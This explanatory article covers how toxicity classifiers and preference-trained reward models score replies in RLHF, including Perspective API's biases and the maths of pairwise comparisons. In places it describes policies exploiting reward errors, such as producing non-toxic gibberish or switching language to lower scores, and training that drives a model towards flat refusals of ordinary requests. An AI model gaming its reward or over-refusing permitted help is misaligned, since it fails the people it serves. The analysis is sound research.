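# Reward models as toxicity signals in RLHF, and what their scores measure

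## Toxicity, harmlessness and the place of a score in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. After its first round of training, a language model continues text in the style of its training data, much of which comes from the internet, so it can continue an insult as readily as harmless text. Developers use RLHF to make the model more useful, less toxic and less harmful. The model being trained is called the policy. It writes a reply to a prompt, the reply receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely.

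When developers train a language model to be less toxic or harmful, the score usually comes from another model. That model may be a toxicity classifier, trained on texts that people have labelled one at a time, or a reward model, which here means a model trained on people's choices between replies.

### Why training needs a score

People cannot rate every reply that a policy writes during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers supplied a core set of 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The reinforcement learning then used 137,000 prompts from the crowdworkers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written, and a reward model scored the policy's new replies to all of them. In *Training language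 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank replies to 33,000 prompts. The 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning had no human labels.

More recent runs are no easier to supervise by hand. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses an automated safety judge as the reward, and a single training run produces 76,800 replies. A person reading one reply per minute would take 1,280 hours, but the algorithm needs the scores during training.

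The developer trains a scorer on a limited number of human judgements, then uses it to score the outputs that people have not judged. The score is a proxy for the target, which is the property the developer wants.

### Toxic and harmful are different properties

Toxicity is language that human raters or a classifier label as rude, hateful or abusive. The most widely used definition comes from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. This definition requires both conditions, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions allowed raters to label a comment "toxic" for rudeness alone or for its expected effect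 on the discussion alone.

Harmlessness is broader than the absence of toxicity. A harmless model does not insult, endanger or help to harm anyone, whatever wording it uses. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) asks that a harmless assistant avoid being offensive or discriminatory, politely refuse to help with dangerous acts, and take care with sensitive or consequential advice. It adds that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and with who is asking and where. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. They invited the workers to provoke the model into either helping with a harmful goal, such as a bank robbery, or using toxic language, which makes toxicity one part of harm in their usage.

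Harm is also harder to judge from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues first asked their labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how someone would use the output. For example, a toxic sentence does damage in a customer chatbot but may be useful as training data for a toxicity detector. They instead asked narrower questions, which they called proxy criteria, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content.

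In a constructed example, a user writes, "My neighbour plays music until two every morning. How do I get back at him?" Three possible replies show how much the properties can differ.

- Reply A: "What an arsehole. Don't do anything stupid though. Write down every damn date and time and take the list to the council."
- Reply B: "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting. You might ring the police anonymously and report that he deals drugs. There is no need for it to be true."
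- Reply C: "I can't help with that."

Now suppose three judges score them, each with one property in mind.

| | Toxicity classifier | Harmlessness judge | Helpfulness judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: swears, harmless advice | marks down | passes, or takes a little off for the language | passes |
| B: polite, harmful advice | passes | marks down | may well pass |
| C: flat refusal | passes | passes | marks down |

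The entries for harmlessness depend on the judge's instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a judge that scores harm from 1 to 5, with a rubric that counts only the harm the reply itself delivers. A refusal, a warning or an off-topic answer gets a 1. Under that rubric, A and C would get a 1 and B about a 3, the level for a serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people. A judge using Askell and colleagues' definition would probably mark A down as well, since that definition covers offensive language.

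B is marked "may well pass" in the last column, even though Askell and colleagues' notion of helpfulness excludes harmful help, because scorers that learn from helpfulness data do not reliably pick up that exception. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on the helpful half, the harmless half or the whole of the HH dataset, the public Helpful and Harmless preference data from Anthropic's project. In their example, a user asks for someone's email address. The harmless-only model scores the refusal higher, and the helpful-only model scores the informative answer higher. Averaged over their test runs, the harmless-only models preferred the right reply 98.7% of the time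 when it was a refusal, but only 5.8% of the time when the prompt merely sounded dangerous and the right reply was an answer. A scorer like that would readily pass reply C.

### What each scorer takes in and puts out

A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely people are to judge the text toxic. It learns from individually labelled texts. To use it as a reward, a developer reverses the scale so that less toxic text scores higher.

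The classifier usually receives no prompt. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective as scoring short texts in isolation, without the speaker, the target or the conversation, and using only the first 501 characters. Reply B depends less on its context than some harmful replies do. For example, "Yes, both together, and don't tell her" could be a plan for a surprise party or for a poisoning, and a classifier that doesn't see the context has to give it the same score in both cases.

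There is also some disagreement about what Perspective's scores mean. Its documentation, as quoted in a question on GitHub, calls the score the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real conversation, so a score of 0.8 doesn't correspond to any stable frequency or severity. The score can still rank texts, which is most of what a training signal has to do. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

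A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number with no fixed range. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of the reply into a score. The training data consist of pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. Because the data include no correct scores, training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit those preferences.

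The standard recipe comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full. It supposes that the probability of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each recorded comparison, training then reduces the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

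Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the reply the person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The function $r$ is the reward model, so $r(x, y_c)$ is its score for the chosen reply. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 becomes 50%, and a difference of 2 becomes 88%. The expression $\sigma(\cdot)$ is thus the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's actual choice, and the minus log turns it into a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

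If the reward model scores both replies equally, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores the chosen reply 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss is therefore largest when the model scores the rejected reply far above the chosen one, and each training step adjusts the two scores to reduce it. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to every score would not change it, so the loss does not determine the zero point of the scale.

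The formula does not include the person's reason for choosing. In Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, so $y_c$ is the reply they did not pick. If a worker sees A and B from the example and picks B as the more harmful, the reward model learns to score A above B for that prompt. The record does not mention the false police report or the swearing.

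### Training against the score

With a scorer in hand, the developer fine-tunes the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a form of the objective that is still standard, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

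The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts $x$ and the replies $y$ that the policy writes to them, so the first term is the average score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own replies, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

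The developer sets the number $\beta$, which controls how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. At $\beta = 0$ only the score counts, while at a very large $\beta$ the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy can give only the three replies about the neighbour, and a harmlessness reward model scores the refusal highest. The objective then has an exact solution, in which each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the three probabilities add up to 100%. The scores and starting probabilities below are invented.

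| Reply | Score | Before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: swears, harmless advice | 1 | 60% | 77% | 7% |
| B: polite, harmful advice | −1 | 35% | 6% | about 0% |
| C: flat refusal | 2 | 5% | 17% | 93% |

The reward model is the same in both runs. With the higher $\beta$, training mostly replaces harmful advice with harmless advice. With the lower $\beta$, it removes the last 6% of harmful advice but also nearly all of the useful advice, because a one-point advantage for refusing is then enough to change the policy a lot. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on the solution as halving $\beta$.

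Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of reply, and it keeps replies close to those the reward model met in training, where its scores have some support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that a policy trained on the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. A toxicity score is easy to exploit because text can be non-toxic without meaning anything. When *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write less toxic text, the KL penalty was important for avoiding a policy that had low toxicity but produced only gibberish. Bai and colleagues, however, set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

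A developer can also use a score without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N replies to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues call this rejection sampling and most often used N = 16. In score-based filtering, the developer scores text and removes any that fails a threshold before training a model on the rest. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that filtered training data with Perspective.

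### What the number measures

Each of these uses treats the score as the target. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a reward model as something for an algorithm to optimise rather than as an accurate representation of human values. That seems the right default, though it is easy to forget in practice. For instance, *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) uses the score of one general-purpose reward model, instead of toxicity filters, to measure both harmlessness and helpfulness. Reply C ought to do well on one of those and badly on the other, but a single score cannot show both results.

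Evaluating a score used in training means checking what property of a reply it measures, and whether it still measures that property after a policy has been trained to raise the score. A scorer can agree with people on ordinary replies and still fail on the unusual ones that optimisation produces. The result is over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the target falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this gap using a second, "gold" reward model as the target.

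*Jev-as-a-Reward* counts the harmful replies that the judge supplying the reward confidently passed. Two other judges, which never contribute to the reward, identify harmful replies by labelling the policy's output during training. If the missed replies make up a growing share of the remaining harm while their rate among all replies falls, training is removing the harm that the rewarding judge can detect faster than the harm it misses. If their rate among all replies rises, the policy is producing more harm that the reward does not penalise.

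## Toxicity classifiers used directly as the reward

The simplest way to train a policy against toxicity is to score each of its replies with an existing toxicity classifier and turn the score into a reward. Researchers ran experiments of this kind in 2022 and 2023 with versions of GPT-2, by then a small, old model. Nobody would build a chatbot that way today, but the pipeline has so few parts that the sources of error are fairly easy to see.

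### One round of training

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the dataset that usually supplies the prompts. They took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each one with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. They then cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, is the prompt, and the language model has to supply the rest. About 22,000 of the roughly 100,000 prompts score 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic. Harmless-looking prompts can still lead a model to produce abusive text, for instance when they end with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

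Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used these prompts to train GPT-2 Large. One round of their baseline method works like this:

1. The policy receives a prompt and samples a continuation $y$ of at most 48 tokens.
2. The training program sends the continuation, without the prompt, to Perspective, which returns a score $P(y)$ between 0 and 1.
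3. The reward is $1 - P(y)$. A continuation that scores 0.9 earns 0.1, and one that scores 0.05 earns 0.95.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes the continuation more likely if its reward beat the prediction of a second network, and less likely if it fell short. PPO limits the size of each update, and a KL penalty on every token holds the policy near the original GPT-2.

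Humans don't take part in this loop. The only human judgement in it comes from raters who earlier labelled the online comments used to train Perspective, and the policy generated none of those comments.

### What Perspective's number means

Gehman and colleagues describe the 2020 version of Perspective as a neural network that Jigsaw trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. Its AUC was 0.97, which means a randomly chosen toxic comment scored above a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. Jigsaw then calibrated the output with isotonic regression, which rescales the scores without reversing the order of any two, so that each score matches how often comments with that score are labelled toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a later version covered 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records.

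In the documentation's example, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight in ten readers would find it toxic. Even if the scores did correspond to such a share, which Hartmann and colleagues dispute, they wouldn't measure severity. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also argue in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 need not be more severely toxic than one scoring 0.5. The higher score only reflects the classifier's greater confidence that the text is toxic.

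Suppose 95% of readers would call a crude but trivial insult toxic, while only 60% would notice the racism in a politely worded remark. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives the insult 0.95 and the remark 0.60. If the reward is one minus this score, the insult gets a reward of 0.05 and the remark gets 0.40. Training would then favour the racist remark over the insult, even though the classifier has made no error.

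The share also depends on who the readers are. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. Jigsaw did not document its raters' demographics, so a developer who uses the score as a reward cannot know whose reactions the policy is learning to avoid.

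RealToxicityPrompts provides some early evidence that Perspective's scores match human ratings less well on text from a language model than on web text. Three of the paper's researchers rated 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%, and the correlation between their ratings and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small and there were only three raters, but the GPT-2 results are the relevant ones for training, where the classifier scores only machine-written text.

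### Measuring the worst of 25 samples

Gehman and colleagues also introduced the two metrics that most later work reports. For each prompt $x$ in the test set $D$, the model writes 25 continuations $y_1, \dots, y_{25}$, and only the highest Perspective score among them counts:

$$m(x) = \max_{1 \le i \le 25} P(y_i)$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of $m(x)$ over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which $m(x)$ is at least 0.5, meaning that at least one of the 25 continuations counts as toxic.

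On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so 0.48 does not mean that about half of GPT-2's continuations are toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.6% chance per continuation would produce that figure, since $1 - 0.974^{25} \approx 0.48$.

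The metrics therefore depend heavily on the number of samples. Wu and colleagues took the maximum over four samples, and others have used 20, so figures from different papers usually can't be compared directly.

### Rewarding each sentence

A reward for the whole reply arrives once, at the last token. If the second of three sentences contains an insult, the algorithm has to work out from many examples that the other two were not to blame. Wu and colleagues tried a denser signal. They queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the change in the score:

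$$r_j = P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence, so $r_j$ is negative if that sentence raises the toxicity score of the text so far. Suppose an empty text scores 0, and the score is 0.05 after a harmless first sentence, 0.80 after an insult and 0.60 after a bland third sentence. The three rewards are −0.05, −0.75 and +0.20. The whole-reply method would give a single reward of 0.40 at the end.

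The sentence rewards add up to −0.60, which is the whole-reply reward of 0.40 minus 1. The intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are added, so the total always equals the whole-reply reward minus a constant. If later rewards aren't discounted, both methods therefore rank finished replies in the same order. The sentence-level version shows the algorithm where the reply lost points, but it inherits every error in Perspective's scores. In the example, the third sentence earns 0.20 for diluting the insult.

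Better localisation still made a large difference to training. The table gives results on the RealToxicityPrompts test set, where toxicity is the average maximum over four samples. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a larger language model, and a lower value suggests more fluent writing. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer word choice during generation without changing the policy's parameters.

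| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Whole-reply reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the whole-reply reward. It also took fewer training steps, with almost no loss of fluency, but it required more queries to Perspective for each example.

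Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity score used for evaluation. Wu and colleagues had people evaluate their separate question-answering experiments, but used only automatic metrics for detoxification. The results show that PPO can lower a Perspective score efficiently, but not how much of the reduction a human reader would notice.

### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, had already asked human raters that question. All of their methods push a model towards text that a toxicity classifier scores low. None of the methods was reinforcement learning, but the findings are relevant to any training that pushes a model the same way.

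They started from a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large corpus of web text, and tried three interventions. In the first, they removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents. In the second, they filtered the model's output. The model generated up to four continuations, and the system returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. They used a separate classifier for this filtering so that Perspective would not be used to evaluate text it had also been used to select. The third intervention was PPLM, a method that uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal representations as it generates text.

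All three lowered the automatic metrics, and combining them lowered the metrics further. These are the toxicity probabilities over 25 samples:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For the human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations per setting, including many with high Perspective scores, and at least three people rated each one. They reweighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. On average, models with lower Perspective scores also got lower human toxicity ratings. Agreement between raters was only fair (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which is typical for this task.

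Raters agreed with Perspective much less at the top of its scale. They judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores predicted, and this gap widened as the interventions got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that Perspective classified as probably toxic were false positives.

False positives can make up a growing share of high toxicity scores even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 high-scoring continuations, of which 900 are toxic and 100 are harmless text that the classifier misjudges. An intervention that removes 95% of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones leaves 45 toxic and 50 harmless. False positives have gone from a tenth of the high scores to more than half because the intervention removed toxic text at a higher rate than harmless text. Further training against the score would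 mostly teach the policy to avoid harmless text.

Much of that harmless text was about minorities. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Some other errors came from cutting continuations off after 20 tokens, which can split a word and leave something like "ass" at the end. That is enough to trigger a classifier.

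Welbl and colleagues then measured what the filtering had cost. They used the model's loss on human-written text, which rises when the text surprises the model more. The strictest data filter raised the loss overall to about the level of a model a third the size. For documents that Perspective rated least toxic it rose by 7%, and for those it rated most toxic by 34%. A developer might accept that, but the loss also rose unevenly across harmless text:

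- The standard model did equally well on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, it did worse on the women.
- It had originally done better on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans. Hispanic Americans then saw the largest deterioration of any ethnic group in the test.
- It was already worse at tweets in African-American English than at tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

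So the filtered models had become worse at representing some groups' speech and at writing about those groups, even in neutral or positive terms. The raters noticed very little of this, rating the continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

The output filter looked better on this test, with similar and small increases in loss for every group. Welbl and colleagues warn that a small gap in loss between groups is weak evidence of fairness, because the share of outputs a filter accepts limits how much it can raise the loss. They prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the model's outputs can raise the loss per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. For a filter that accepts a quarter of all outputs and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.014, even if the filter rejects every mention of female actors. A large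 gap between groups is still evidence of bias.

The metrics can also show a disparity that human raters don't see. When prompted with tweets, the strictly filtered model had a toxicity probability of 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for White-aligned English. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the scores. With only 100 samples per setting, the human ratings can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the one measured with Perspective.

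### Correcting identity bias in the reward

The bias plausibly comes from the training data. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind Perspective, says the model scores text by its similarity to comments people have called toxic. Words for minority groups appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to score the words themselves as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues note that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

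Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to remove identity bias from the reward by training a better toxicity classifier and using that as the reward. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, starts from a public Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments with human toxicity ratings. For about 405,000 of these comments, raters also recorded which identities the text mentions. The classifier learns six tasks at once on a shared network: detecting toxicity, identifying its type (such as a threat or an insult), and four separate tasks of recognising mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. The hope is that a network trained to recognise a mention of Muslims, for example, as separate from toxicity will be less likely to use it as a sign of toxicity.

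For the toxicity task, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This excluded about 396,000 comments, or 22% of the data, that some raters but fewer than half had called toxic. Identity and dialect seem most likely to matter in these contested cases. The shared network could still learn from them through the other tasks, but the toxicity output, which supplies the reward, was not trained on them.

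They then trained the small version of GPT-2 with PPO and a KL penalty. On toxic prompts, its toxicity probability over 20 samples fell from 0.70 to 0.04, and on non-toxic prompts from 0.23 to 0.005. They also tested prompts about specific groups:

| Prompts about | GPT-2 | Reinforce-Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 |
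| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 |

The gaps between groups nearly vanish, which is encouraging, but there are reasons to be careful. Faal and colleagues took all of these figures from Perspective, whose treatment of identity terms motivated the project, and collected no human ratings. A policy could get low scores on prompts about African Americans either by writing about them fairly or by changing the subject.

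The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the identity tasks. The six-task classifier detected toxicity better than a single-task version, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89 against 0.77. But this comparison covered only the classifiers, and only their overall performance. Without a policy trained on the single-task reward, it is hard to say whether the identity tasks closed the gaps or whether any strong reward would have pushed all the groups close to zero.

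Without the KL penalty, the policy also began producing non-toxic gibberish. Given a prompt about two Asian girls talking, it produced a few ordinary words and then repeated "cour" to the end.

### The same text in German

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective scores vary with a text's language even when its content is the same. In scores they collected in 2022 and 2023 for millions of tweets, German tweets scored much higher than others. The median score for German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines was 0.132, and it fell to 0.012 after machine translation into English.

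Nogara and colleagues checked in several ways whether translation software might be toning down insults. Italian tweets barely changed their scores when translated into English, while a sample of 10,000 German tweets dropped by a median of 0.085. Translating Italian tweets into both German and English gave similar results. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones, although German encyclopedia articles are unlikely to be ruder.

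The German scores were also distributed strangely. More than 10% of them shared a few values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault in the model. The team looked for a cause in umlauts and particular words but found none, and couldn't inspect the model itself.

The median difference was 0.085, but the gap was larger for tweets with high German scores. At the common threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more of the same tweets in German than in English. Because of this bias, a multilingual policy trained on $1 - P(y)$ could raise its reward by answering German prompts in English. Errors in other languages go the opposite way. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi term of abuse that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97, and a reward with that error would barely penalise the abuse.

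### A private instrument that changed and is now closing

Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective from time to time, since slurs and coded language change, but it did not provide numbered versions that users could keep using. Pozzobon (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, warned that these unannounced changes had undermined comparisons between models. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, changed their ranking.

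Changes to Perspective probably affected the results above too. Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 0.48 for the small GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts in 2020. Two years later, Faal and colleagues got 0.23 for the same model, before any detoxification. Taking 20 samples instead of 25 would explain a fall to about 0.41 at most. Their smaller set of test prompts may account for some of the rest, but a change in Perspective seems the more likely explanation. Comparing a new method's score in 2022 with a published baseline from 2020 could therefore have shown toxicity falling by half even if the method had no effect.

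Changes to a classifier are arguably worse for training than for evaluation. If the provider updates the classifier halfway through a run, the policy starts optimising a different reward, and nobody can restore the old one to find out what changed.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that researchers used it to filter training data, label datasets and grade the resulting models. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors could then do well on the test because the test contained the same errors. They conclude that a research field should own and govern the instruments it measures with, and that an instrument should be independent of whatever it evaluates. The sentence-level experiment lacked that independence because it used Perspective both to train the policy and to grade it. They also note that Jigsaw published far more about its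 system than its competitors did, so the long list of known faults doesn't show that Perspective was worse than the alternatives.

Perspective will shut down at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or higher quotas after February, and it offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers check some old results. But nobody will be able to rerun the experiments that used Perspective as the reward, because training needs scores for newly generated text that the archive doesn't contain.

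### What replaced them

The closure should disrupt research more than the training of current assistants, because by 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI were already taking their rewards from models trained on people's choices between replies. More recent projects, such as *Jev-as-a-Reward*, use a language model as a safety judge. Toxicity classifiers still help to choose training examples, so a bad score affects which texts a model learns from.

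Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, is the closest substitute for Perspective, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but the model behind its default name can change without notice, which also happened with Perspective.

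Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with public weights that classify text according to a written policy in the prompt. A developer can keep the reward the same throughout training by saving a copy of the weights and the prompt. But whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as harmful, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked model versions.

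Unlike Perspective, a reward model trained on preferences receives the prompt as input, though it can still be biased about identity. It also lacks direct toxicity labels, because a preference label records only which response the rater chose, whereas Perspective's raters judged whether each comment was toxic.

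## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot determine

Developers never have enough preference labels, and some of the labels they have are wrong. But even unlimited comparisons from careful raters would leave some things undetermined.

### From choices to score gaps

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a positive strength $s$. When a person compares replies $i$ and $j$, the chance of choosing $i$ is its share of their combined strength, $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. People would choose a reply of strength 3 over one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers, so, as Lambert explains, the usual form writes each strength as $s = e^r$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives the logistic function used in the training loss:

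$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

For a gap of 1.0, this is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

Now suppose that a share $q$ of all raters would choose $i$ and that the developer can ask as many of them as necessary. Writing $d$ for the gap, the average loss on this pair is $-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-q$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the true one, at

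$$d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A 73% share gives a gap of 1.0, a 60% share gives 0.41 and an even split gives 0.

Even in the ideal case, the gap between two replies' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much less harmful it is. Perspective's scores had a similar problem. If everyone agrees that a reply with one mild swear word is worse than the same reply without it, no finite gap is large enough, and the fitted gap keeps growing until training stops or another constraint limits it. A 60/40 split over dangerous medical advice produces a gap of only 0.41.

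The model also assumes that score gaps add up. If 73% of people choose $i$ over $j$ and 73% choose $j$ over $k$, each gap is 1.0, so the gap between $i$ and $k$ is 2.0 and the model predicts that 88% will choose $i$ over $k$. This lets a reward model rank replies that nobody has compared directly, but people's choices don't have to follow this rule.

### Every prompt has its own zero

Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added can even differ from prompt to prompt. Take any function $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the reply, and define new scores $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt, so

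$$r'(x,y_c)-r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c)+C(x)-r(x,y_r)-C(x) = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

The offset cancels in every comparison, and more data wouldn't help.

The user whose neighbour plays music all night gets two replies, one suggesting a false police report and the other suggesting a brick through the neighbour's window. A second user wants to resign from a job and gets two harmless draft letters, one warm and one curt. If 73% of raters find the false report less harmful than the brick, and 73% find the warm letter less harmful than the curt one, both sets of scores below fit these choices perfectly.

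| Prompt | Reply | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | False police report | 0.5 | 3 |
| Neighbour | Brick through the window | −0.5 | 2 |
| Resignation | Warm letter | 0.5 | −2 |
| Resignation | Curt letter | −0.5 | −3 |

In the second set, both harmful replies score above both harmless ones. The false report gets the higher score for its prompt in both sets, and no label marks it as unacceptable. Crowdworkers trying to make a model misbehave, as in Anthropic's project, must have faced some pairs like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a developer should evaluate a reward model on held-out comparisons, calibration and the behaviour it produces in a policy, rather than treat its raw score as an absolute value.

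A real reward model is probably less arbitrary than the second set suggests. One network scores all prompts, so it can't set each offset freely. If it has learned from other comparisons that encouraging crime lowers a reply's score, it may well give both the false report and the brick low scores. This generalisation would be useful, but the loss doesn't measure it, and a language model that reads the prompt can easily learn a prompt-dependent offset.

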